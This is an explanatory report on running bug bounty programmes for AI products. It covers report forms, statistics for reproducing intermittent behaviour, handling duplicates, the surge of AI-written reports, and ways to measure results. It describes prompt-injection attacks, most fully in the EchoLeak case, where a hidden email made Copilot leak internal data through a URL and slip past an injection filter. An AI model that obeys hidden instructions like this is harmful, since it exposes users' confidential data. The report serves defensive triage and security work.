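A conversation's identifier is often more useful than a screenshot, because staff can use it to confirm that the conversation took place and look up what the system did, including tool use that the researcher never saw. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to include one. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted something even easier, such as an automatically generated link to the session. Researchers should also save the text of the conversation, in case the vendor has deleted its logs by the time staff read the report.

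A company shouldn't require researchers to explain what caused the behaviour they report. Outsiders usually can't know whether it comes from the training data, user feedback or a system prompt, as academics pointed out when Longpre and colleagues asked for comments on their FLARE-AI form. An optional field for the researcher's best guess can still help.

### One form for several vendors

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI after comparing 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd was the shortest, with seven fields, and the form from the US research organisation MITRE was the longest, with 53. Long forms put researchers off, but with short ones triagers have to write back for missing details.

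Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and HackerOne. Some were security researchers, who tried out early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. From the survey and these conversations, the team identified five design problems:

- Researchers often don't know which reporting channels exist or what will happen to their report.
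- It is hard to tell which flaws each system accepts, and the systems classify them in incompatible ways.
- Forms collect different information and often omit details that triagers need.
- Recipients rarely share reports with other affected organisations.
- Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form blocks the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, but a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.

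The reporter can then download the report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, or send it to several recipients at once. If a jailbreak works on models from three vendors, the reporter can fill in one form, select all three vendors, and add CERT/CC or an incident database. The report is machine-readable, so each recipient can import it into its own system. The form also covers whether the reporter has published the flaw or intends to. Recipients called this information critical for setting priorities, but only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, asked for it.

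Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage. They used trial sessions to remove confusing terms and add missing options, but did not compare the form with existing ones. Sending a report to several vendors doesn't release the researcher from any non-disclosure agreement. A form that lets someone notify dozens of organisations at once could also spread bad reports as easily as good ones. A company can avoid that risk by copying the open-source questions into its own form.

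### Reproducing a behaviour that comes and goes

A year into its AI bounty, Google reported that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough for staff to reproduce the behaviour. Models in the same family can differ in subtle ways, and tuning can vary between products or over time, so a problem may disappear and come back. The response can also change when everything else stays the same. A triager who can't reproduce the behaviour can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour happens "about once every hundred times".

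For a rare behaviour, a short calculation shows how long it is worth trying. If the behaviour occurs with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. Ten attempts give only about a 10% chance of seeing Google's one-in-a-hundred behaviour. For a 95% chance, the triager needs 0.99^n to be 0.05 or lower. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.99 gives 298.1, so it takes 299 attempts.

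| True reproduction rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

A script can easily make 299 attempts if the assistant only writes text. If each attempt sends an email or changes a record, staff need a test environment they can reset after every run.

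Extra attempts only help if the triager's conditions match the researcher's. Suppose an injection works 80% of the time when the assistant's memory is on and never when it is off. A triager with memory off could try it 299 times, see it fail every time, and wrongly conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. It is therefore better to check the logs of the original conversation first. If they show that the behaviour occurred, the report is right, and staff can look for the condition that differs.

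The triager should then repeat the attack with the same version, settings, tools and conversation history. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the conversation, because a model that has just refused a request may be more likely to refuse it again. Repeated attempts in the same conversation would then not be independent, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

Failing to reproduce a report 20 times in a row doesn't show that it is false, because the reported behavior could still occur in up to about 14% of attempts (at the 95% confidence level). "Not seen in 20 attempts" is a more accurate entry in the file than "invalid", and it helps the next triager decide what to do if a similar report arrives.

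When the behaviour does appear, staff still need to estimate how often it occurs, particularly if the programme has a minimum rate, such as OpenAI's 50% for third-party injections. Suppose an injection works on 14 of 20 attempts. The observed rate is 70%, but luck can move a result a long way in such a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

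(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 14 successes in 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. Since the lower limit is below 50%, the test doesn't firmly establish that the injection meets OpenAI's minimum. One more success would have been enough, because 15 out of 20 gives 53% to 89%. Doubling the attempts at the same observed rate would also have been enough, because 28 out of 40 gives 55% to 82%.

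A programme with a minimum rate should therefore publish how many attempts staff will make and how they treat borderline results. A fair rule would reject a report only if the whole interval lies below 50%, which at 20 attempts means five successes or fewer. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 50% would be too strict, because at 20 attempts an injection with a true rate of 60% would fail about seven times in eight. Under the fairer rule, the company would sometimes pay for an injection that works 45% of the time, but it should want to fix that one too.

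Staff should calculate the rate from their own attempts. A researcher who runs several batches of 20 and reports the best one will overstate the rate, perhaps without meaning to.

### Grouping duplicates by cause

Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports that differ only slightly in their prompts or outputs could flood a shared system. They suggested software that compares meaning as well as exact wording. Such software is useful for sending similar reports to the same person, who then has to check whether they share a cause.

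A company might receive four reports about its email assistant. In the first three, instructions hidden in an email, a calendar invitation and a PDF each make the assistant forward the user's messages to a stranger. The hidden texts look nothing alike, but the company could stop all three attacks by requiring approval before the assistant writes to a new address, so the reports count as duplicates for payment. The fourth report uses almost the same email as the first, but the assistant sends the messages out through a web request. The approval step would not stop this attack, so the report describes a separate flaw.

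Staff can check a grouping by applying the planned fix to a test version and rerunning every report in the group. Any attack that still works needs its own entry. This check is fair only if the fix is as narrow as possible. Cutting off the assistant's access to email would stop all four attacks, but that wouldn't justify denying the fourth researcher a reward. A company that pays before it has a fix will sometimes get the grouping wrong and should accept that it will occasionally pay twice for the same flaw.

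A programme that pays only the first reporter also needs to define who was first. If only the time of submission counts, researchers have a reason to send a vague report immediately and add the evidence later. Paying for the first report that staff can reproduce removes this incentive.

Duplicate reports are still worth recording. If five people find the same injection in a week, attackers can probably find it too. This holds even if all five used the same AI tool, because attackers can use it as well.

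### Sending each report to the right team

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they have to divide reports among security, privacy, safeguards, safety and user support teams. FLARE-AI suggests a team based on the type of impact the reporter selects. This is enough to decide who reads a report first, but which team can fix the flaw depends on its cause. Staff can usually narrow down the cause by changing one part of the system at a time.

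| What staff find | Team | Typical fix |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour also occurs when they call the model directly, outside the product | Model | Further training |
| A filter that should have blocked the output missed it or reacted too late | Safeguard | Retrain or adjust the filter |
| The assistant had a tool, permission or source document that it should not have had | Product | Remove the access, require approval or correct the document |
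| One account can reach another account's data, whatever the model writes | Security | Repair the access controls |

Many flaws need more than one fix. In the email example, the product team may be able to add an approval step within days, while the model team may have to wait for the next round of training. So the report should go to the product team first, with a linked task for the model team. One named person should remain responsible for the whole report. Otherwise, each team may close its own part while the attack still works. If data is leaking, the security team should stop the leak before anyone investigates the cause.

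### The flood of machine-written reports

Receiving, reproducing and sorting reports takes staff time, and in 2026 several programmes ran short of it because AI tools had made reports easy to produce. The best-documented cases are bounty programmes for conventional software.

The clearest record comes from curl, whose maintainers had run a bounty with HackerOne since April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the bounty would stop on 31 January 2026. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had tried milder measures first. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced the number of bad reports, but not enough.

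Two weeks after the bounty ended, Stenberg (2026) noted in *Daniel's week* that fewer reports were coming in. He was reluctant to draw conclusions, because curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time and some worthless AI-generated reports were still arriving. In March, curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by late April the junk was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Of these, 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 5% in 2025. If both figures are right, curl was receiving reports of real vulnerabilities at more than six times the 2025 rate.

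Stenberg attributes the better reports to changes in tooling, not to the end of the bounty. When a reader asked what the project had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

Better reports did not reduce the curl team's workload. In one April week, curl received seven reports and confirmed one vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* for 11 April. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, but the team still had to read and assess them. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in a post, quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*, that his wife had become concerned about his working hours.

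Google's open-source bounty shows that a ban on AI-written reports may achieve little. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to the programme in March 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Seven months later, Google froze new product reports because automated submissions had risen so sharply. Markovic notes that Google will still process reports received before 1 October, may accept some others through its Cloud bounty, and has promised an update in early 2027.

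Intel is a much weaker example. In September 2026 it suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw and replaced it with an unpaid disclosure programme. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* suggested that AI-generated reports might have been part of the reason, but Intel gave none. The unpaid programme may attract fewer useful reports as well as fewer bad ones. In 2020, 105 of the 231 CVEs Intel addressed came through the bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

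Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. On 27 March, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, saying that AI-assisted research was finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, stopped paying rewards because it depended on that fund.

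HackerOne's own figures support both explanations. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that submissions have risen to 2.8 times their January 2025 level and valid reports to 1.9 times. The valid share has therefore fallen by about a third. Sprague could not give a reliable split between AI-written and human-written reports, because many good ones combine AI and human work.

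The company's other statements are harder to reconcile. In spring 2026, HackerOne said that the share of findings confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. In November, Lee (2026) reported in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the ratio of useful to useless reports was improving, even though the third quarter had brought a record number of submissions. These statements may cover different periods and define a good report differently. Some of the apparent fall in the valid share may also be temporary, since Sprague says a growing proportion of reports is waiting for more information or a final decision.

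### Are AI-product bounties affected too?

There is very little public evidence about low-quality reports to AI bounty programmes. Winston AI, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, temporarily closed its public bounty after low-quality or automated reports strained its reviewers, according to Splunk. Splunk is a security vendor promoting its own approach to triage, and it doesn't say whether the reports concerned Winston AI's models or its website. Sprague reports that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222%, but gives no figure for invalid ones. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, which suggests that it wasn't trying to discourage submissions.

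False reports can be harder to disprove for AI products than for conventional software. A maintainer can often disprove a false claim about source code by reading the relevant lines. If somebody claims that a chatbot leaks data once in a hundred attempts, a triager needs 299 failures in a row to rule out that rate with 95% confidence, and a machine can generate another such claim in seconds. Requiring a minimum reproduction rate removes some of this work. If the minimum is 50%, an attack that meets it has at most about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so staff can set a report aside after five failures.

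But an AI vendor that runs its product on its own servers has evidence that curl's maintainers lack. It can check whether the conversation in a report exists and whether the assistant did what the researcher describes, so it can reject an invented attack before anyone tries to reproduce it.

### Remedies

A working proof is the most useful thing to require if software can check it. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes XBOW, an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributed its success to verifying findings with deterministic checks, which give the same result every time, instead of asking a language model. A company could check injections similarly by placing a unique code in a test victim's mailbox. If the code turns up on the researcher's server, the data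 has leaked.

This works less well for harmful content, where somebody has to judge the answer. It would also exclude people who notice a serious problem but can't build a demonstration, such as a tenant who is given the wrong deadline for a benefit. They need an ordinary reporting channel alongside the bounty.

Paying more for high-quality reports does little to deter invalid ones, but it can speed up the handling of valid ones. OpenAI adds a bonus for quality, while Microsoft factors it into the base award. Under the Copilot rules of April 2026, a critical case of inference manipulation earns $8,000 for a high-quality report, $5,000 for a medium-quality one and $2,000 for a low-quality one. This gives a researcher who has found such a flaw a strong reason to spend another few hours on the evidence.

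Restricting who can submit reduces the number of reports directly. Node.js received over 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than its team could handle. According to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), Node.js then required researchers to have a "Signal", a HackerOne score based on how programmes judged their earlier reports, of at least 1.0. This deals with the weakness in curl's bans, since a new account starts without a score. GitHub instead split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

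A score requirement shuts out the newcomers whom payment is meant to attract. Since 19 February 2026, researchers without a score have had to contact the Node.js team on Slack instead. That is reasonable for a small project, but a company could be more welcoming by letting each new account submit one or two reports, then lifting the limit once staff confirm one.

The requirement doesn't seem to have solved the problem for Node.js either. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, August 2026), a Node.js triager described receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI and usually with three to five duplicates. That count may include reports for other projects. People with good scores also use AI.

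Automated checking is cheap enough for most programmes to try. Elastic, a search and security software company, has historically received 600 to 850 bounty reports a year, and its analysts spend most of their time on reports they eventually close as informative or not applicable. It built an AI agent to take over some of this work. Kakavas writes in *Agents vs. agents* that the agent costs $2 a report and matches human decisions 85% of the time, based on calibration against 3,300 real reports.

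The 85% agreement rate may overstate how well the agent performs. If 80% of a programme's reports are invalid, a system that rejected every report would agree with the human triagers 80% of the time and never find a vulnerability. A company should check what share of valid reports the agent would have closed. At Elastic's historical volume, a 15% disagreement rate means the agent and the triagers would disagree on about 90 to 130 decisions a year, and wrongly closing a valid report is usually much worse than wasting an hour on an invalid one.

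Automated triage has a further problem in an AI bounty because many reports contain text written to hijack a language model. An agent reading such a report could follow its instructions and, for example, mark it as critical. The agent should therefore run without access to other reports or internal systems, and a person should make the final decision on rejections and payments. Within those limits, the agent can check that a report is complete, look for possible duplicates and run the first 20 attempts to reproduce the problem.

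Once most reports are valid, as at curl, filtering them reduces the workload less, and the company needs more help with fixes. About 70% of security leaders in HackerOne's 2026 research said confirmed findings arrived faster than their teams could deal with them, according to Help Net Security. Google directs researchers excluded by its open-source pause to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to the code. Engineers still have to review these patches, and a poor patch can waste as much time as a poor report.

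Outsiders can rarely patch a commercial AI product, because they can't see its code or retrain its model. They can still propose a narrower permission, a corrected source document or a set of variants to test a fix against. A company could pay extra for any of these that its engineers use.

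## What AI bounties find compared with software bounties

Companies publish few results from their AI bounties, and some count the reports they received while others count those they accepted or rewarded. Even so, the figures suggest that AI flaws account for a small share of bounty spending, and that many of the flaws researchers find in AI products are ordinary software flaws.

### Google's AI and cloud results

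In the year after publishing its first AI criteria in October 2023, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which Google described as similar to the rate across its wider bounty programme.

This yield isn't low for a bounty. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security software company has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions (19%) to the public programme it has run on Bugcrowd since December 2017. The comparison is rough because Google counted changes and Sophos counted rewards.

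Google handled these early AI reports in its abuse programme. In 2024 that programme received over 250 valid reports on all subjects and paid over $290,000, according to Google (2025). AI reports seem to account for roughly a sixth of the money, though the AI figures and the programme totals cover slightly different periods.

Google paid over $17 million in rewards across all its programmes in 2025. Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* doesn't give an annual total for AI, but it gives results for four live events where invited researchers attacked chosen products.

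| Event in 2025 | Targets | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokyo, April | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June | Cloud | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | Not specified | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City, October | AI, Android, cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

Google paid more than twice as much per report at the cloud event as at the AI event. The cloud flaws may have been more serious, or the difference may reflect Google's reward rates or the people it invited. The averages cover every report filed, including any that Google rejected, so the average reward for a successful report may have been higher.

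Google also paid about eight times as much at the Tokyo event as it had for its first year of AI reports, for half as many reports. This is more likely because Google had picked skilled people and given them a deadline and a target than because its AI products had become that much more dangerous in the meantime.

Press reports put Google's 2025 rewards for AI flaws at $890,000, about 5% of its total, but differ on which programme paid them. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole sum to the dedicated AI programme. heise online's *Google* attributes only $390,000 to it, which is more plausible because the programme didn't open until October. By comparison, Google's cloud programme processed 1,774 reports and paid over $3.5 million that year.

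Even the $890,000 may leave out rewards for some flaws in AI products. Google's Chrome bounty now has reward categories for AI features, and its Android bounty pays for flaws in how Gemini runs on phones. A separate AI total becomes less informative as a company builds more AI into its other products.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and HackerOne

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or nearly 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The programme is for conventional security flaws, so the count mainly covers flaws in the websites, accounts and applications around OpenAI's models. A company can't use it to estimate how many prompt injections or jailbreaks its own bounty would attract. It also can't tell how much work OpenAI's triagers did without knowing how many reports they rejected.

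Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That total covers all its bounties, without separating AI from Windows, cloud services and other products.

The closest available figure for AI bounties comes from Zero Day Quest, Microsoft's hacking contest for cloud and AI products. The 2026 contest drew nearly 700 submissions and paid $2.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft pays $2.3M for cloud and AI flaws at Zero Day Quest* (2026), a summary of a BleepingComputer article. Researchers identified over 80 high-impact flaws. The summary's examples are all conventional: exposed credentials, ways to make a server send requests on an attacker's behalf, and access to other customers' data. The totals combine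 cloud and AI flaws, so few of the flaws may be specific to AI.

HackerOne has broader data because it hosts bounties for many companies. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counts 84,900 valid reports and $81 million in rewards in the year to June 2025. According to SecurityBrief, just over $2.1 million of that money, or less than 3%, was for AI flaws. HackerOne's next report, for the year to June 2026, counts 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in rewards.

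HackerOne also sells AI testing, so it gains when customers worry about AI flaws. In March 2026, it launched a paid test for prompt injection under a headline about AI vulnerabilities surging 540% (HackerOne, 2026). That figure is the one-year growth in valid prompt injection reports, while valid AI reports of all kinds had grown by 210%.

Valid AI reports rose by 210% over the year, while the number of programmes that had AI in scope or received a valid AI report grew by 270%. Reports reached 3.1 times their earlier level and programmes 3.7 times, so the average programme received about 16% fewer valid AI reports than before. The growth in programmes is enough to explain the growth in reports, without assuming that AI products became easier to attack.

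Total rewards for AI flaws grew faster than the number of reports, to almost 4.4 times their earlier level, so the average AI reward rose by about 40%. The average could have risen because researchers found worse flaws, companies raised their rewards, or higher-paying companies joined.

The growth also seems to have slowed. HackerOne (2026) says valid AI reports grew by 222% in two years. If this starts from the same base as the 210%, reports grew by only about 4% in the second year. HackerOne may have changed its definitions between the reports, but a company shouldn't plan its staffing as if AI reports will triple every year.

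Conventional findings are changing as well. In the year to June 2025, valid reports of cross-site scripting on HackerOne fell by 14%, to 13,197, while reports of improper access control rose by 18%, to 8,787. Reports of a related flaw, in which changing an identifier opens somebody else's record, rose by 29%, to 6,016. Researchers earned an average of about $1,265 for reporting this related flaw and about $635 for reporting a cross-site scripting flaw.

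Williams explains in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that automated tools are good at finding familiar patterns, but finding access-control flaws requires understanding how a system is meant to work. Cross-site scripting accounted for 78% of the valid reports that autonomous "hackbots" submitted to HackerOne. Access-control flaws matter particularly for AI assistants, because an assistant that searches a company's files can show an employee anything that careless permissions allow.

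### How the main types of finding differ

A broken access check and a successful prompt injection each count as one finding, but they take different amounts of work to reproduce, and the company can be much surer that it has fixed the access check.

| Finding | How staff reproduce it | Who can fix it | How complete the fix is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web or access-control flaw in an AI product | Repeat the request from a second account, usually with the same result each time | The product's engineers | Usually complete for that flaw |
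| Indirect injection that leaks data or causes an action | Run it many times against a test victim with the same tools and files | The product team can block the route, and the model vendor can make the model more resistant | The block can be complete, but the model may still follow hidden instructions |
| Extraction of a system prompt | Ask in several new chats and compare the answers with the real prompt | Whoever wrote the prompt | Complete in effect once the prompt contains no secrets |
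| Extraction of a model | Check whether the attacker's copy matches the original, or behaves like it | The model vendor | The vendor can stop further copying but can't take back a copy |
| Content failure | Run it many times and have somebody judge the answers | The model vendor, or the deployer if a source document is wrong | Rarely complete, unless the cause is a document or setting |

Software fixes can fail too, for example when engineers repair one page and miss another with the same mistake. But engineers can search the code for the mistake and test each place they find it, whereas nobody can search a model for every wording that would trigger the same behaviour.

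System prompt extraction is the type of finding most likely to inflate a programme's results. HackerOne's valid reports of system prompt leakage grew by 557% in two years, faster than valid AI reports as a whole. A researcher can often demonstrate this flaw with only a chat window, and Microsoft normally won't pay for it. A company that accepts these reports should separately count the prompts that contained a password, a customer's details or anything else an attacker could use.

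Reports of misinformation grew by 455%. Many public bounties exclude false answers, so some HackerOne customers must be accepting reports that others would reject. HackerOne classed 65% of the growth in valid AI reports in the year to June 2025 as security and 35% as safety, which includes misuse and unreliable output. Therefore, not every programme centres its rules on security as the large vendors do.

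### EchoLeak and a lock-screen bypass

EchoLeak is the best-known example of an indirect injection in a business product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research team of an AI security company, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

The attack began with an email containing instructions for Copilot, written as if they were meant for a person. The employee who received the email didn't have to open it or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question about their work, it could retrieve the email along with confidential internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put information from those documents into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. The attack had to get past a filter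 for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links and images.

Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, and gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored the attack as needing no user interaction, so it didn't count the employee's routine question to Copilot as interaction.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the CVE entry in June 2025. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any of them.

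EchoLeak combined a weakness in the model with weaknesses in the software around it. Blocking the automatic request to an outside address stops this theft even if Copilot still follows the instructions hidden in the email, and engineers can test the block. But an attacker who finds another way to send data out can use the same kind of email again. A company should therefore record the injection and the way the data got out as separate problems, and not close the first because it has fixed the second.

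Researchers have also found conventional flaws in Google's Gemini on Android phones. According to heise online, these were logic errors that allowed actions such as bypassing the lock screen. A triager with the same phone and software version should get the same result every time by following the researcher's steps. The attacker normally has to be holding the phone, which makes these flaws less severe than an attack anyone can send by email.

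Google can fix an error like this by making the software check that the phone is unlocked before the assistant does anything private. The check doesn't depend on how the request is worded, so the fix can cover every wording. But it may take longer to protect users, because a flaw in software on the phone remains until the owner gets an update, whereas Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone at once.

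### What policies cover and what goes wrong in public

Vendors' policies concentrate on technical flaws, but public complaints about AI are often about content. To compare the two, Piao and colleagues took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, covering the period up to December 2024. They linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors in their survey and sorted these incidents by type of risk:

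- Discrimination and toxic content made up 26%.
- Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems made up 25%.
- Misinformation made up 15%, almost all of it false or misleading information.
- Breaches of privacy made up 11%.

Content safety is the largest group of public incidents in Piao and colleagues' figures, but the figures don't clearly support their claim that it accounts for most incidents. The two clearest content categories, discrimination and misinformation, add up to 41%, and elsewhere they give 47% for toxic content and false information. Model theft and adversarial examples, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cover at length in their policies, together made up less than 10%.

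Policies and incidents would probably differ even if the database were complete. When a bounty works, the company fixes the flaw before anybody exploits it, so no incident occurs. A low number of publicly known model thefts could mean that vendors worry about theft too much or that their precautions work, and the incident data can't show which.

Counting incidents also hides their size, because an offensive answer to one person and a leak affecting a million people can each be one entry. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of company mentions in the incidents, but its products have very many users, so the share doesn't show that they are less safe than a competitor's.

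Vendors were also slow to update their rules. Academic researchers first copied a model through its public interface in 2016, but no vendor in the survey put this attack, called model extraction, explicitly in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors reacted faster to language models. Asana, which makes project-management software, was already accepting prompt injection reports in 2020. The incident figures don't show that a bounty would find content failures more cheaply than ordinary users do.

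### Why payouts and report counts are poor measures of safety

Microsoft's bounties received 1,469 eligible reports in the year to June 2025, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*, and 2,531 the year after. Reports rose by 72%, while payments rose by only about 18%, from $17 million to $20 million, so the average reward per report fell from about $11,600 to $7,900. These totals do not show that Microsoft's products had become much less safe or that their flaws had become less serious.

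Microsoft (2025) had meanwhile put all its online services in scope by default, including new ones from release, and begun rewarding some flaws in other companies' code. ITPro attributes about 300 additional reports to the wider awards, which would explain more than a quarter of the increase. eSecurity Planet also describes a sharp rise in AI-driven reports in the second half of the year.

Prices affect payouts even more directly. In April 2025, Microsoft kept a 100% bonus on all Copilot rewards, so it paid double the base reward for the same flaw (Microsoft, 2025). Prices can also affect the number of findings. According to Williams, 73% of HackerOne programmes that cut their rewards saw a drop in valid reports, and half saw a drop in critical ones. A company can therefore reduce the number of flaws it learns about by paying less for them, even though the undiscovered flaws remain in its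 systems.

The number of flaws reported also depends on the tools researchers use. Wordfence, which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% to about 66% by spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). A rise in reports can therefore mean that researchers with faster tools are finding old flaws sooner. Raw submission counts are even less reliable, because they include the false machine-written reports that OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) records.

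Estimates of the money a bounty saves are hard to verify, because nobody can observe a breach that didn't happen. HackerOne (2025) calculates, using its own method, that its customers avoided $3 billion in breach losses in a year, about $37 for every dollar of rewards. A company that wants to justify its budget would do better to describe five serious flaws it fixed and what each could have cost.

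### Better measures

The time it takes to stop an attack is more informative than the number of reports, provided that the company includes unresolved reports in the measurement. HackerOne found that average resolution time fell from 135 days to 62, while the number of open valid reports grew by 131%. Both can happen if teams resolve the easy reports quickly and leave the difficult ones open.

If a company receives ten reports, fixes five in ten days each, and still hasn't fixed the other five after 200 days, its average resolution time is ten days, because the average counts only fixed reports. The company should also publish, at least internally, how many serious reports are open and how old the oldest one is. For AI flaws, it should record when it blocked the harm separately from when the model vendor reduced the underlying behaviour, since the vendor's change may come months later or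 never.

Another useful measure is the share of serious flaws that the company discovers before they hurt anyone. If it learned of 12 serious flaws in a year, nine from testers and three from customers or attackers, its testing found 75% of the flaws it knows about. The other three are worth investigating, since the bounty may have excluded the affected product or testers may have lacked the right kind of test account. The percentage will be too favourable because it can't include flaws that nobody has noticed.

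Two groups of testers working independently can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first group finds 20 distinct flaws and the second finds 15, of which ten are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws there are. The estimated total is:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the groups found 25 distinct flaws, so an estimated five remain undiscovered. This method was developed to estimate animal populations, and it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Both groups will find the obvious ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher than five. Groups that use the same AI tools will overlap even more, which lowers the estimate further. The company also needs to group reports by cause before counting them, or ten wordings of one injection will count as ten flaws.

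Hours of effort, which Anthropic reports for universal jailbreaks, are also a useful measure for injections. A company can give two groups of similarly skilled testers the same assistant, goals and time limit, one group before a change and the other after it. If the first group needs eight hours to steal a test record and the second still hasn't succeeded after 40, the change has probably helped, although with only one trial of each, the difference could easily be due to luck.

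A company should judge its fixes by how often an old attack, or a close variant, works again after the product changes. A bounty that pays for 50 prompt injections contributes little if half of them work again on the next model. A bounty that pays for ten can be worth more if the company blocks the routes those attacks used and keeps checking that they stay blocked.

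## Running an internal bounty for a custom integration

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft run bounties on their own products, so a company that has connected a vendor's model to its own records and tools has to arrange testing of that connection itself. OpenAI's Safety bounty, for example, covers OpenAI's own agents and, according to the technology news site DIGIT, the connectors that link them to email, databases and file storage. Its scope does not include a refund assistant that an online shop has built on an OpenAI model. Researchers in OpenAI's programme couldn't test the assistant properly anyway, because they don't have the shop's permission and can't tell whether the assistant can open one customer's orders or everybody's.

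### Who fixes what

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that connects it to data and tools, and the way people use it. With a finished product such as Copilot, the vendor is responsible for most of the first two. A company that builds its own assistant is responsible for the application layer, which includes configuration, data sources, connectors and plugins, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products for this reason.

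CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, works through a case in which a prompt injection makes a customer-facing chatbot expose personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability four ways:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it.
- The platform provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart.
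- The application developer answers for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and responding to the incident.

A company with a custom integration is both the developer and the deployer, so it controls how much a successful injection can reach.

The division is less clear for tools. CoSAI gives the makers of agent frameworks (software for building and running agents) primary responsibility for safety controls around tool use, and the application developer a supporting one. That makes sense for controls such as isolating the code an agent runs, but a framework's maker can't know that a particular shop never refunds more than the price of an order, so the shop has to set that limit.

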